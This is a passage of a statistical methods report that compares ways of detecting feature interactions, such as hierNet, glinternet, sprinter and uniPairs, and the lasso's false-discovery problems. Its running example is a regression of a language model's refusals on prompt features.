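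Bien and colleagues also argue that hierarchy reduces the number of variables that need to be measured. A model with five main effects and their ten products has 15 coefficients and uses five variables, while a model with 15 products that share no variables uses 30. In an example that classified olive oils by their fatty acids, hierNet models with five nonzero coefficients required measuring four acids on average, compared with six for the all-pairs lasso. Measuring fewer variables matters to a researcher who pays people to label each feature of a prompt, but it does not show whether the interactions are real.

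### hierNet

The simplest way to impose hierarchy is to choose the main effects first and then consider only their products. hierNet instead estimates everything at once. It starts from the all-pairs lasso and limits each feature's interactions by the size of its main effect. With $\hat y$ for the fitted values and $\gamma_{jk} = \gamma_{kj}$ for the coefficient of $x_jx_k$, the ideal version is

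$$\min_{\beta,\gamma}\; \tfrac12\lVert y - \hat y\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_j|\beta_j| + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{j\neq k}|\gamma_{jk}| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{k\neq j}|\gamma_{jk}| \le |\beta_j| \;\text{ for every } j$$

The sum has a factor of one half because it counts each pair twice. If the coefficients are arranged in a square table, the constraint limits the sum of the absolute values in row $j$ to at most the size of feature $j$'s main effect. A nonzero $\gamma_{jk}$ appears in both row $j$ and row $k$, so both main effects must be nonzero, which is strong hierarchy.

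In the refusal model from the start of the report, whether the constraint holds depends on how the features are coded. The coefficients were 0.10 for a weapon, 0.05 for fiction and 0.30 for their product, so the interaction was too large to satisfy the constraint. If each feature occurs independently in half the prompts, standardising the columns changes the coefficients to 0.125, 0.10 and 0.075, and the constraint holds. If each occurs in a tenth of the prompts, they become 0.039, 0.024 and 0.027, and the constraint fails because the interaction coefficient is slightly larger than the one for fiction.

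This problem is hard to solve because the constraint is not convex. A main effect of 1 or −1 allows an interaction of 1, but the midpoint between those two solutions has a main effect of 0 and still has the interaction. An algorithm can therefore stop at a solution that is not the best one. Bien and colleagues replace each main effect with a difference of two nonnegative numbers, $\beta_j = \beta_j^+ - \beta_j^-$, and relax the constraint to

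$$\sum_{k\neq j}|\gamma_{jk}| \le \beta_j^+ + \beta_j^-$$

The penalty on main effects becomes $\lambda\sum_j(\beta_j^+ + \beta_j^-)$. Both numbers can be positive, so $\beta_j^+ = 3$ and $\beta_j^- = 2$ give a main effect of 1 but allow interactions that add up to 5. The penalty is then 5λ instead of λ. Bien and colleagues prove that strong hierarchy still holds with probability one when the outcome is continuous and a very small extra penalty makes the solution unique, because the two numbers then almost never cancel exactly. But they can nearly cancel, so the main effect that accompanies an interaction may be tiny, and its presence is little evidence that the interaction is real.

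The weak version drops the requirement that $\gamma_{jk} = \gamma_{kj}$ and uses the average of the two as the product's coefficient. One of them can then be nonzero while the other is zero, so the model needs only one of the two main effects to include the interaction.

Bien and colleagues also work out how the constraint changes the lasso. Where the all-pairs lasso shrinks every estimate by λ (with the columns suitably scaled), hierNet uses these amounts:

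| Version | Main effect $j$ | Interaction of $j$ and $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | $\lambda - \alpha_j$ | $\lambda + \alpha_j + \alpha_k$ |
| Weak | $\lambda - \alpha_j$ | $\lambda + 2\min(\alpha_j, \alpha_k)$ |

The number $\alpha_j$ is never negative, and it is zero whenever feature $j$'s interactions are below their limit. Suppose λ is 1, $\alpha_j$ is 0.3 and $\alpha_k$ is 0. The strong version shrinks the main effect of $j$ by 0.7 and the interaction by 1.3, while the weak version shrinks the interaction by 1, as the ordinary lasso would.

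If two features have large main effects, both values of α are usually zero, and hierNet then treats their product exactly as the all-pairs lasso does at the same λ. It therefore gives no extra protection against false interactions between important features, including those that curvature produces.

### glinternet's overlapping groups

In *Learning interactions through hierarchical group-lasso regularization*, Lim and Hastie (2013) regard main effects as deviations from the overall mean and interactions as deviations from the main effects, so they think an interaction rarely makes sense without main effects. Their method, glinternet, uses the group lasso to get strong hierarchy. The group lasso penalises the length of a whole vector of coefficients and usually sets either all of them or none of them to zero.

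glinternet gives each main effect two coefficients. One belongs to a group of its own, and the other shares a group with the interaction and the other variable's main effect. For two continuous variables the penalty is λ times

$$|a_1| + |a_2| + \sqrt{\tilde a_1^2 + \tilde a_2^2 + a_{12}^2}$$

The fitted main effects are $a_1 + \tilde a_1$ and $a_2 + \tilde a_2$, and $a_{12}$ is the interaction. If the interaction is nonzero, its group is active, and the model also includes both main effects. Lim and Hastie prove that an ordinary group lasso without overlapping groups gives the same solution, so the method is easier to compute.

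An interaction adds less to the expression above when its main effects are already in the shared group. On its own, an interaction of 1 adds 1. If the group already contains main effects of 3 and 4, the same interaction raises the group's length from 5 to √26, or about 5.10, an increase of only 0.10. This is why glinternet tends to select interactions with main effects before interactions without them.

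For categorical variables with $L_1$ and $L_2$ levels, the length of the shared group is $\sqrt{L_2a^2 + L_1b^2 + c^2}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the sizes of the main effects in the group and $c$ is the size of the interaction. When $c = 0$, this is at least $a + b$, the penalty for keeping the main effects in their own groups. Lim and Hastie conclude that glinternet selects only main effects when the true response is additive.

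That argument ignores noise, and it is weakest for binary features. When each feature has two levels and $a = b$, the penalty on the shared group is exactly $a + b$, so the main effects can move into it without increasing the total penalty. If one main effect is larger, the excess can stay in its own group. Raising $c$ from zero then adds only about $c^2/4a$ to the penalty, while the fit improves in proportion to $c$, so any noise makes the interaction nonzero. If a researcher enters her features as two-level categories and the method keeps ten main effects, it will also keep all 45 of their pairwise products unless she penalises the shared groups more heavily.

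When there are very many variables, glinternet also uses main effects to choose which pairs to consider. Lim and Hastie describe a case with 10,000 variables and about 50 million pairs. They take the 100 variables most strongly related to what the current model leaves unexplained, and consider only the roughly one million pairs that include at least one of them. This search follows weak hierarchy, even though the fitted model satisfies strong hierarchy. It excludes pairs in which neither variable has a visible effect of its own.

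### The FAMILY framework

Haris, Witten and Simon (2018), in *Convex Modeling of Interactions with Strong Heredity*, show that several of these methods differ only in the shape of one penalty. Their framework, FAMILY, places all the coefficients in a matrix $B$. Row 0 and column 0 hold the intercept and main effects, and the remaining entries hold the interactions. The method then minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\lVert y - \hat y\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1\sum_j P_r(B_{j\cdot}) + \lambda_2\sum_k P_c(B_{\cdot k}) + \lambda_3\lVert B_{-0,-0}\rVert_1$$

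where $P_r$ penalises each row, $P_c$ penalises each column, and the last term penalises the interactions individually. A row contains one main effect and all the interactions of the same variable. If $P_r$ and $P_c$ add up absolute values separately, the result can be the all-pairs lasso, which has no hierarchy. If they use the Euclidean length of a row or column, a nonzero interaction brings in its main effects.

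hierNet corresponds to a penalty equal to the larger of two numbers, the absolute main effect and the sum of the absolute interactions. Interactions add nothing to this term until their sum exceeds the main effect. Haris and colleagues show that the main effect then has an outsize role in deciding whether the whole row is zero. With the Euclidean penalty, the main effect counts no more than any single interaction.

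FAMILY can also use different variables for the rows and the columns. An evaluator could put prompt features in the rows and personas in the columns, and search only for interactions between a feature and a persona. Haris and colleagues also sketch a weak version, in which the row and column penalties apply to separate copies of each interaction, so either main effect is enough to admit it.

### Squares and higher powers

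Leaving curved main effects out of a regression can produce false interactions. *A Hierarchical Integrative Group Lasso (HiGLASSO) Framework for Analyzing Environmental Mixtures* (Boss, Rix and colleagues, 2020) applies strong hierarchy to these effects. The method replaces each variable with a group of curves, such as splines. Each interaction coefficient is the product of one coefficient from each variable's group and a multiplier of its own. If all the coefficients in either group are zero, the interaction disappears, so strong hierarchy holds for main effects of any shape the curves can represent.

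Schultz and Taylor-Rodriguez extend hierarchy to powers of any order with an inheritance graph. A term's parents are the terms obtained by lowering one of its exponents by one. The parents of $x_1^2x_2$ are $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2$, and the parent of $x_1^2$ is $x_1$. A model is well-formulated if it contains the parents of every term in it.

Their method, inherited local shrinkage, is Bayesian. Before seeing the data, it gives each coefficient a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2\tau^2\omega_\alpha^2$. Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, τ is a scale shared by all terms, and $\omega_\alpha$ is the local scale of term α. A small local scale pulls a coefficient strongly towards zero. The method adds one rule, that a term's local scale may not exceed that of any of its parents:

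$$\omega_\alpha \le \min_{\alpha' \in \mathrm{pa}(\alpha)} \omega_{\alpha'}$$

If the data do not support $x_1$, its local scale shrinks, and so do the local scales of $x_1^2$, $x_1x_2$ and every other term that descends from it. Conversely, support for a descendant can keep its parent's local scale large. In one simulation, the true model contained $x_2x_3^2$ but not its parent $x_3^2$. The method estimated a small effect for $x_3^2$ but kept its local scale large, because shrinking it would also have shrunk the local scale of $x_2x_3^2$.

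The method shrinks coefficients but never estimates one as exactly zero, so it does not select terms. To compare it with hierNet, Schultz and Taylor-Rodriguez added a rule that selects a term if its average estimate is more than half the ordinary least-squares estimate. That rule needs a unique least-squares solution, so it cannot be used when there are more terms than observations. It also does not check whether a selected term's parents are also selected. A researcher who wants a list of interactions therefore depends on a cutoff with no known error rate.

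The graph does not settle the choice between a square and a product either, because $x_1^2$ and $x_1x_2$ both descend directly from main effects and the rule gives neither priority. The researcher still has to include the square as a candidate and check which of the two fits the data better.

### The errors that hierarchy allows

None of these rules limits the proportion of false interactions. Suppose that ten features have real main effects and no pair interacts. All 45 pairs satisfy strong hierarchy, so any interaction the method selects is false. The number selected still depends on the penalty, which Bien and colleagues prefer to choose by cross-validation, a method for improving prediction. When Haris and colleagues simulated data with 15 real interactions that obeyed strong hierarchy, hierNet and the all-pairs lasso both had an FDR of about 82% for interactions before any refitting.

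The rule can also remove real interactions. If the researcher chooses main effects first and misses one of ten real ones, strong hierarchy excludes all nine of its pairs with the others. In the earlier calculation with 50 features, a real interaction had a 77% chance of detection among 45 candidates and a 46% chance among all 1,225. Suppose its two main effects are found independently of each other and of the interaction's estimate, and ten main effects survive. Strong hierarchy then detects more real interactions than a full search only if each main effect has at least a 77% chance of being found. For weak hierarchy, the threshold is about 58%. Main effects large enough to be found this often are plausible for common features, but much less so for rare ones.

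A false main effect causes the opposite problem by admitting too many pairs. Adding one to the ten real main effects raises the number of candidate pairs from 45 to 55 under strong hierarchy and from 445 to 484 under weak hierarchy. If the true interactions follow strong hierarchy, every added pair is null. Ten false main effects would raise the totals to 190 and 790. Strong hierarchy would still exclude 84% of the 1,225 pairs, but weak hierarchy would exclude only 36%, down from 64% with no false main effects.

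Strong hierarchy can also add false main effects. If the only real term is a product of two variables, the model must still include both main effects, which are null. The researcher can treat them as part of the coding and count errors only among interactions, but she should decide this before she reports an error rate.

Defenders answer that exact violations of hierarchy need special circumstances, since shifting the variables' zero points slightly would restore the main effects. The algebra is correct, but it does not help a method that has to detect those main effects in noisy data. Their better reply is that hierNet chooses main effects and interactions together, so a strong interaction can enter the model by making its main effects worth including. This cannot happen in a stepwise procedure that chooses main effects first. Bien and colleagues found that hierNet was much less affected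 than the stepwise method when real interactions had no main effects, although the all-pairs lasso found more of those interactions.

Weak hierarchy is an alternative that loses fewer real pairs, but it can leave the result ambiguous. If the truth is a pure product $x_1x_2$, a model can satisfy the weak rule by including either $x_1$ or $x_2$, and the data may not favour one over the other. Under strong hierarchy, the single smallest model includes both. Schultz and Taylor-Rodriguez cite a result of this kind for Bayesian model selection, where the strong rule leads to one smallest adequate model in large samples and the weak rule can leave several.

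Tibshirani, who co-authored hierNet, has since made hierarchy optional in work with Echarghaoui. Their two-stage method selects main effects first, then lets the researcher require both, one or neither of an interaction's main effects. It drops the requirement if the first stage finds no main effects. They recommend this method when main effects are likely and hierarchy is believed to hold, and a one-stage method without hierarchy when departures from hierarchy are expected. This position is more modest than McCullagh and Nelder's and suits 0/1 features better, because zero has a meaning for these features and a rare combination of them may leave almost no main effect.

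## The case for searching every pair and relying on sparsity

A search that starts from main effects can miss real interactions between features that have little or no effect on their own. In the earlier case of a model that refuses only when two rare features occur together, the main effects accounted for as little as 4% of the variance in refusals, and the interaction accounted for the other 96%. Searching every pair tests for that interaction directly. Yu and colleagues, who designed a method for such searches, note that methods that select main effects first often need to detect every real main effect at that stage, which requires those effects to be large enough to detect.

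Searching more pairs also reduces power less than one might expect. A Bonferroni correction at the 5% level requires a t-statistic of 3.26 for 45 candidate pairs and about 6.5 for the 537 million pairs of a 32,768-feature dictionary, provided the p-values are accurate that far into the tail. The t-statistic of a real interaction grows with the square root of the sample size, so four times as much data lets a researcher search twelve million times as many pairs with the same power. The search works only if few interactions are real, because two thousand prompts may be enough to find a dozen large coefficients but cannot determine all 537 million.

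The main objection to searching every pair used to be the computing resources it required. Storing every product of those 32,768 features for 2,000 prompts would take about 8.6 terabytes at eight bytes per number, and fitting the all-pairs lasso requires going through the products many times. A method that needs each product only once can compute it, compare it with the best found so far and discard it. Yu and colleagues report that their method, sprinter, searched about 10 billion interactions among 140,000 variables in under seven hours on a single processor, including five-fold cross-validation. The running time grows in proportion to the number of observations.

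### How a product displaces a main effect

The all-pairs lasso is the simplest way to rely on sparsity, but it tends to keep just one of several highly correlated columns. If a product is highly correlated with a main effect, the lasso may keep the product and drop the main effect.

Suppose that one feature, present in half the prompts, affects refusals and that nothing else does. Ten other features, such as being written in English, each occur independently in 95% of prompts. The product of the real feature with any of these ten is almost the same column as the real feature, with a correlation of 0.95. If the columns are standardised, the first term to enter the lasso as the penalty falls is the one most strongly correlated with the response. The real feature should win on average, but noise can reverse the order. If $t$ is the expected t-statistic of the main effect and $r$ is its correlation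 with a product, the product comes out ahead with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-t\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For $t = 4$ and $r = 0.95$ this is about 26%. With ten such products, the chance that at least one of them beats the real main effect is about 95%, so the first term selected is usually a false interaction. If the expected t-statistic is 20, the chance falls below 1%. The problem therefore mostly affects main effects that are real but modest.

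Centring the features before multiplying them removes this correlation when they are independent, but not in general when they are correlated.

### sprinter

Yu and colleagues designed the three-step method sprinter around a reluctance principle, which is to prefer a main effect over an interaction if all else is equal. One of those colleagues, Jacob Bien, was also first author on the hierNet paper.

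It first fits a lasso to the main effects alone and computes the residual $r = y - X\hat\theta$, the part of the response that the main effects have not explained. It then goes through all the products once and keeps those for which

$$\mathrm{sd}(r)\,\bigl|\mathrm{cor}(Z_{jk},\, r)\bigr| > \eta$$

where $Z_{jk}$ is the product of features $j$ and $k$, and $\eta$ is a threshold. Finally, it fits a lasso of the original response on all the main effects and the products it has kept.

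Unlike hierarchy, reluctance does not tie an interaction to its own two main effects. If $x_3x_4$ is almost a linear combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$, sprinter will tend to leave it out, whatever the main effects of $x_3$ and $x_4$. But it can select a product that explains something no combination of main effects can, even when neither variable in the product has a main effect.

The earlier example of rifles ($X_1$) and weapons ($X_2$) shows the difference when nearly all prompts that mention a rifle also count as mentioning a weapon, as in Yu and colleagues' version. If $Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_1X_2$, both main effects are real, so strong hierarchy permits the product. But sprinter's first step can fit $2X_1 + X_2$, which leaves almost nothing in the residual for the product to explain. This simpler model is wrong only for the few prompts that mention a rifle but don't count as mentioning a weapon,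 perhaps because the rifle is a toy, where it predicts 2 and the response is 1.

Under the joint definition, the product in this example has a coefficient of 1, so omitting it is a missed discovery. Yu and colleagues deliberately accept such misses because they aim to recover only interactions whose pure part, the part that main effects cannot explain, is large enough to matter for prediction. This suits a researcher who wants the simplest adequate description of ordinary prompts, but works less well for an auditor who cares about the rare exceptions.

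The first step can also include squared variables, which leaves little of their effect in the residual for products to pick up. Tay and Tibshirani (2020), in *Reluctant generalized additive modeling*, apply the principle to curved main effects more generally. They fit a lasso to the original variables, fit a smooth curve of each variable to the residual, and then fit a lasso to the variables and the curves together.

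Their method also applies reluctance in the last step. It scales each curve down to a standard deviation that is, by default, 0.6 times the average for the original variables. A curve then needs a coefficient 1/0.6 times as large to have the same effect, so its penalty is about 67% higher. By contrast, sprinter penalises main effects and products equally in its last step, so a product that has passed the screen can still displace a main effect.

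The screen has a related weakness because the lasso in the first step shrinks the main effects it selects. If the columns have unit length, each selected main effect still has an inner product of $\lambda$ or $-\lambda$ with the residual. If a product has a correlation of 0.95 with that main effect, this contributes $0.95\lambda$ in magnitude to the product's own inner product with the residual, even if the product has no effect. Refitting the selected main effects by least squares before computing the residual would remove this contribution. Yu and colleagues allow other regression methods in the first step.

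### What sprinter guarantees

Yu and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the tails of the variables and the sample size, a suitable threshold $\eta$ keeps all the important interactions and limits how many others pass. If main effects explain the whole interaction signal, no interactions pass. sprinter's prediction error is then comparable to that of the all-pairs lasso. The theorem does not limit the share of false interactions in the final model.

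The suitable threshold depends on unknown quantities, including the strength of the interactions, so in practice sprinter keeps the $m$ products most correlated with the residual. Common choices for $m$ are $n$ and $n/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of observations, which gives 2,000 and 264 for 2,000 prompts. A study with 30 features has only 435 pairs, so the first choice keeps all of them and the second keeps 61%, even if no interaction is real. The final step is then close to an ordinary all-pairs lasso. With 32,768 features, the second choice keeps only 264 of 537 million pairs, but it keeps that many whether 200 interactions are real or none are.

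### uniPairs and its three-variable regressions

In uniPairs, Echarghaoui and Tibshirani use p-values to decide how many pairs to keep. The screening step, TripletScan, regresses the response on $x_j$, $x_k$ and $x_jx_k$ for each pair and records the p-value of the product's coefficient. It drops pairs whose regression is numerically unstable, which excludes any product identical to one of its main effects.

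These small regressions are fast, easy to run in parallel, and don't require fitting all the main effects first. But each one leaves out every variable outside the pair. In the earlier example, a model refused requests for technical detail, and two other features appeared to interact because requests with both were especially likely to ask for such detail. TripletScan would find that false interaction even if the researcher had recorded requests for technical detail, because the regression for the pair would not include them. sprinter would fit the main effect of such requests in its first step, so little of the false interaction would remain in the residual. Yu and colleagues raised this objection in 2019 to earlier methods that adjust only for a pair's own main effects.

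Echarghaoui and Tibshirani use small regressions because they want interactions that are visible in the data for the pair alone, which they consider more credible and easier to interpret. Anyone can check such an interaction by comparing four averages. In observational data, however, that comparison can mislead for the same reason the regression can.

### The gap rule

TripletScan sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and looks for a gap between a group of very small ones and the rest. It measures each gap on a log scale:

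$$G_r = \log p_{(r+1)} - \log p_{(r)}, \qquad r = 1, \dots, M-1$$

The raw version of the rule keeps all pairs before the largest gap, so it always keeps at least one, even when no pair truly interacts. The normalized version multiplies each gap $G_r$ by its rank $r$, giving $H_r = rG_r$, and keeps nothing unless the largest $H_r$ exceeds a threshold.

The threshold comes from supposing that no pair is real and that the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Given the value of $p_{(r+1)}$, the $r$ smaller p-values are then independent and uniform between 0 and $p_{(r+1)}$. The ratio $p_{(r)}/p_{(r+1)}$ is the largest of $r$ independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1, so it falls below $x$ with probability $x^r$. Since $G_r$ is minus the log of this ratio,

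$$P(G_r > g) = P\!\left(\frac{p_{(r)}}{p_{(r+1)}} < e^{-g}\right) = e^{-rg}, \qquad P(H_r > h) = e^{-h}$$

Multiplying by the rank therefore gives every gap the same distribution. The gaps are also independent, because the distribution of the ratio does not depend on $p_{(r+1)}$ or on any larger p-value. The probability that all $M-1$ weighted gaps stay below $t$ is $(1-e^{-t})^{M-1}$. Setting this equal to $1-\alpha$ gives

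$$t_{\alpha,M} = -\log\!\left(1-(1-\alpha)^{1/(M-1)}\right)$$

For 435 pairs and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 9.04. The table shows how much larger the next p-value must be for a gap to exceed it.

| Pairs kept | Required ratio of the next p-value to the last one kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8,460 |
| 5 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1.09 |

Weighting by rank helps when several real pairs differ in strength. Suppose the three real pairs have p-values of $10^{-20}$, $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-8}$, and the smallest null p-value is 0.002. The largest raw gap comes after the first pair, so the raw rule misses the other two. The weighted gaps are 23, 9 and 37. The largest comes after the third pair, so the normalized rule keeps all three.

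A single real pair is harder to detect with the gap rule. The smallest of 434 null p-values is typically about 0.0023, so the real pair's p-value must be below about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ to be detected, compared with 0.000115 for Bonferroni. If its t-statistic has an expected value of 4, the gap rule will detect it about one time in eight, while Bonferroni will detect it more than half the time. The gap rule does better when many pairs are real, because their gap has a higher rank. This also carries a risk, because at the rank in the last row of the table, a 9% difference between neighbouring p-values is enough to keep 100 pairs.

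### Where the 5% guarantee stops

The threshold limits the chance of keeping any pair when no pair is real. Once some pairs are real, they change the ranks of the null pairs, so the threshold no longer limits false discoveries.

Suppose ten real pairs have p-values far below all the others. The gap after the smallest null p-value is then the eleventh gap, so the rule multiplies it by 11, rather than by 1 as it would if no pair were real. This raises the probability that the weighted gap exceeds 9.04 from about 0.01% to $e^{-9.04/11}$, or 44%. In general, if cutting at a gap between two null p-values would give a false discovery proportion of $f$, the weighted gap exceeds 9.04 with probability $e^{-9.04f}$. This is 1.1% for $f = 0.5$, and there may be many such gaps. The rule cuts at one of them only if its weighted gap is also the largest. Very strong real pairs usually prevent this, but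 weaker ones may not.

The p-values are also unlikely to be independent, because products that share a feature are computed partly from the same column. Adjusting for main effects removes the resulting correlation if the features are independent, but not if they are correlated. If the features are Gaussian with pairwise correlations of 0.5, and the response is unrelated to any of them, the test statistics of two pairs have a correlation of 0.6 if the pairs share a feature and 0.4 if they don't. The calculation that gave 9.04 doesn't apply in that case, and the true chance of keeping a null pair could be above or below 5%.

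The individual p-values may also be wrong. The ordinary t-test assumes that the noise has constant variance, but each small regression treats all omitted effects as noise, and the variance of that noise generally depends on the features. Echarghaoui and Tibshirani tried standard errors that allow for this but found in preliminary experiments that these worked less well for screening.

### The univariate-guided lasso

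uniPairs then combines the main effects with the pairs that TripletScan kept, using a method called UniLasso. For each term, it regresses the response on that term alone and computes leave-one-out predictions, in which the prediction for each prompt comes from a fit to all the others. It then fits a lasso to these predictions, allowing only nonnegative weights $\theta$. If a term's slope in its own regression is $\hat b$, its final coefficient is $\theta\hat b$.

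A term must therefore have the same sign in the final model as it has on its own, or be left out. A final coefficient of $c$ requires a weight of $|c/\hat b|$, so halving a term's slope $\hat b$ doubles the penalty for the same coefficient. UniLasso thus tends to exclude terms that matter only after adjusting for others.

Echarghaoui and Tibshirani prove that this step can exclude every null term. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the event that the fit contains no null term and estimates every real coefficient to within a constant times $\lambda$. Their theorem states that

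$$P(\mathcal{G}) \ge P(\text{the screen keeps every real pair}) - K_4\,p^2 n\, e^{-K_5\phi}$$

where $p$ is the number of features, $\phi = \min\!\left(n\lambda^2, \sqrt{n\lambda}, \sqrt{n}\right)$, and $K_4$ and $K_5$ are constants. The screen and the fit may use the same prompts. The theorem requires that:

- the joint model is correct, with a bounded number of real terms and bounded coefficients, and neither the features nor the noise have very heavy tails
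- every candidate term varies enough, and no real term is nearly a combination of the others
- every real term has a slope on its own that is not close to zero and has the same sign as its coefficient in the joint model
- every null term has a slope on its own that is small compared with $\lambda$, which must itself be below a fixed limit.

These conditions are plausible in a balanced experiment, where the features are independent and uniPairs centres them before multiplying. Null products then have slopes of zero. The conditions are much less plausible for prompts collected from users. In the earlier Gaussian example with correlations of 0.5 and one real product, null products have slopes of 0.4 or 0.6 times the real coefficient. The penalty must be much larger than these slopes, so the permitted error in the real coefficient may exceed the coefficient itself.

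The theorem also gives no numerical bound for an actual study, because it does not specify the constants. It treats $\lambda$ as fixed, while uniPairs chooses it by cross-validation. The bound is also weak when the screen has a low chance of keeping every real pair. In Echarghaoui and Tibshirani's simulations, the final uniPairs models contained only about a fifth of the real interactions on average, which suggests that this chance is often low. For the two-stage version, they prove a similar result for main effects but not for interactions, which that version selects with an ordinary lasso.

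### False discoveries on the lasso path

All these methods end with a lasso. In *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) show that the lasso can fail to separate real terms from null ones even when the effects are strong, the columns are independent and there is no noise. The lasso path is the series of models that the lasso produces as $\lambda$ falls.

Their theorem concerns a matrix of independent Gaussian entries with $n$ rows and $N$ columns. Both numbers grow while their ratio $n/N$ approaches a constant $\delta$. A fixed fraction $\epsilon$ of the coefficients is nonzero on average, a condition known as linear sparsity, and the coefficients are independent draws from one distribution. Let TPP be the share of real terms that the lasso has selected and FDP the false discovery proportion. Then, with probability approaching one, every model on the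 path down to any fixed positive $\lambda$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{FDP} \ge q^*(\mathrm{TPP}) - \eta, \qquad q^*(u) = \frac{2(1-\epsilon)\Phi(-t^*)}{2(1-\epsilon)\Phi(-t^*) + \epsilon u}$$

where $\eta$ is any small positive number and $t^*$ depends only on $u$, $\delta$ and $\epsilon$. The bound $q^*$ rises from zero as the lasso finds more of the real terms. It does not depend on the size of the effects or on the noise, and choosing $\lambda$ from the data cannot avoid it. Null terms do not enter ahead of all the real ones, but some enter before the last real ones do.

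In a simulation with 1,010 observations and 1,000 variables, Su and colleagues gave 200 variables a coefficient of 4 and added noise with variance 1. Ranking the variables by their least-squares estimates put those 200 first. In 100 repetitions, the lasso selected an average of about 32 of them before its first false variable. By the time it had selected all 200, an average of 15% of its selections were false.

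The cause is shrinkage. The lasso underestimates each selected coefficient, so part of every real effect remains in the residual. When many real terms have entered, these remainders together act like noise, which correlates by chance with some null columns. A null column enters when its inner product with the residual exceeds $\lambda$. Stronger effects don't help because the remainders grow in proportion to $\lambda$. Once all $k$ real terms have entered, a null column's inner product with the remainders has a standard deviation of about $\lambda/\sqrt{n/k-1}$. The share of null columns that enter is therefore about $2\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{n/k-1}\right)$, which closely approximates the theorem's bound at full power when $n$ is several times $k$.

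The table applies this approximation to Su and colleagues' simulation and to a study with 2,000 prompts and 100 features, which give 5,050 main effects and pairwise products in total.

| Observations | Candidate terms | Real terms | Null terms that enter | False discovery proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,010 | 1,000 | 200 | 35 | 15% |
| 2,000 | 5,050 | 100 | 0.1 | below 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 5,050 | 200 | 13 | 6% |
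| 2,000 | 5,050 | 250 | 39 | 14% |

Sparsity therefore protects against this problem when it is strong enough. According to earlier theory discussed by Su and colleagues, the lasso can select all the real terms and no others if their effects are large and they number fewer than about $n/(2\log N)$, or 117 in the study with 100 features. However, this result is for very large samples. Su and colleagues also simulated 250 observations of 1,000 variables, 18 of them real, which is just within the limit. When the lasso had found all 18, on average 13.4% of its selections were false, even though the real variables' coefficients were more than nine times the standard deviation of the noise. Without noise, the figure was 1.7%, almost exactly the theorem's bound.

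Product columns violate several of the theorem's assumptions. They are not Gaussian, and 4,950 products computed from 100 features cannot all be independent. They may also be correlated with main effects. The theorem assumes that all coefficients come from one distribution, but interactions may tend to be smaller than main effects. The percentages for the 100-feature study are therefore only illustrative. Su and colleagues consider independent Gaussian columns a favourable case and expect similar problems more generally.

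A balanced experiment is an exception. If it includes every combination of the features equally often, and the researcher centres the features before multiplying them, the columns are exactly uncorrelated in the sample. The remainders of real effects left by shrinkage are then uncorrelated with the null columns, so they no longer cause false discoveries. A researcher who uses prompts collected from users can remove the sampling noise by reading exact probabilities from the language model, but the shrinkage noise remains.

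Examining terms one at a time does not avoid the problem either. Su and colleagues point out that when a regression contains only one variable, all the other real effects act as noise. With $k$ independent effects of equal size, the expected t-statistic of each is at most about $\sqrt{n/(k-1)}$, however strong they are. For 200 effects and 2,000 prompts, this limit is 3.2, while a Bonferroni correction for 4,950 pairs requires 4.4. TripletScan has nearly the same limit because it adjusts only for the two main effects in each pair. sprinter has a higher limit when most real terms are main effects, because its first step removes much of their contribution before the search.

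Su and colleagues also show that a different penalty, on the number of nonzero coefficients, can separate strong real terms from null ones in their setting. Finding the exact solution with this penalty may take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. They cite other statisticians who recommend using the lasso only to shortlist variables. Each term on the shortlist then needs its own evidence, either from prompts not used to choose it or from resampling methods such as stability selection, which repeats the selection on random subsets of the data.

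## The case for setting an error rate: tests, resampling and fresh data

The elbow rule that Lauziere and colleagues used kept 37 pairs of worked examples for each model, with no limit on how many were null. People who want an error rate fixed in advance object that nobody can audit such a list. If a researcher claims an FDR of at most 10%, a critic can run her procedure on many simulated datasets without interactions and check that it selects an interaction in at most 10% of them. If she claims only that her interactions improve prediction, she could be right however many of them were false.

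### P-values after a search

The p-value of a null term is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, provided the researcher chose the term without looking at the data. The smallest of 435 independent null p-values averages 1/436, or about 0.0023, and has about a 63% chance of being that small or smaller. If a researcher searches all 435 pairs and reports the best one at p = 0.0023, that result would therefore be ordinary even if no pair interacted.

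A Bonferroni correction for all 435 pairs fixes this, but researchers often correct only for the terms the search selected. Suppose she keeps the ten pairs with the smallest p-values, tests them again on the same data, and divides the 5% significance level by ten. If none of the 435 pairs truly interacts, the chance that at least one passes is about 89%. Refitting the terms selected by a lasso with least squares and using the resulting p-values leads to the same kind of error.

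Suzumura, Nakagawa and colleagues (2015), in *An Efficient Post-Selection Inference on High-Order Interaction Models*, demonstrated the problem in simulated data with no real effects. From 166,750 terms (100 binary features and all their products of two or three), they selected the ten most strongly related to the response. Ordinary least-squares tests of those ten produced false positives more often than the intended 5%. Testing on a separate half of the data kept the rate at 5%, as did adjusting each p-value for the search.

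### What to shuffle

A permutation test repeats a search on shuffled data to estimate what the search would find by chance. The simplest version shuffles the response, so each prompt receives the refusal share of another prompt. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) uses this version in a procedure called PINT. PINT refits the model to the shuffled response many times and measures how much each feature's effect still appears to vary between inputs.

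Shuffling the response preserves the correlations between features, but it removes main effects along with interactions. The null hypothesis is therefore that no feature has any effect, and a main effect alone can be enough to reject it. In the earlier example, one feature occurs in half the prompts and affects refusals, and the test is applied to its product with an indicator for English, the language of 95% of prompts. If the feature's correlation with refusal is 10 standard errors from zero, the product's is about 9.5. In shuffled data, the product's correlation is rarely more than 2 standard errors from zero, so the test detects an interaction where there is none. *A General Framework for Formal Tests of Interaction after Exhaustive Search Methods* (Edwards, Turner and colleagues, 2010) describes this failure in a popular method for searching combinations of genetic variants, which could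 not distinguish interactions from independent main effects.

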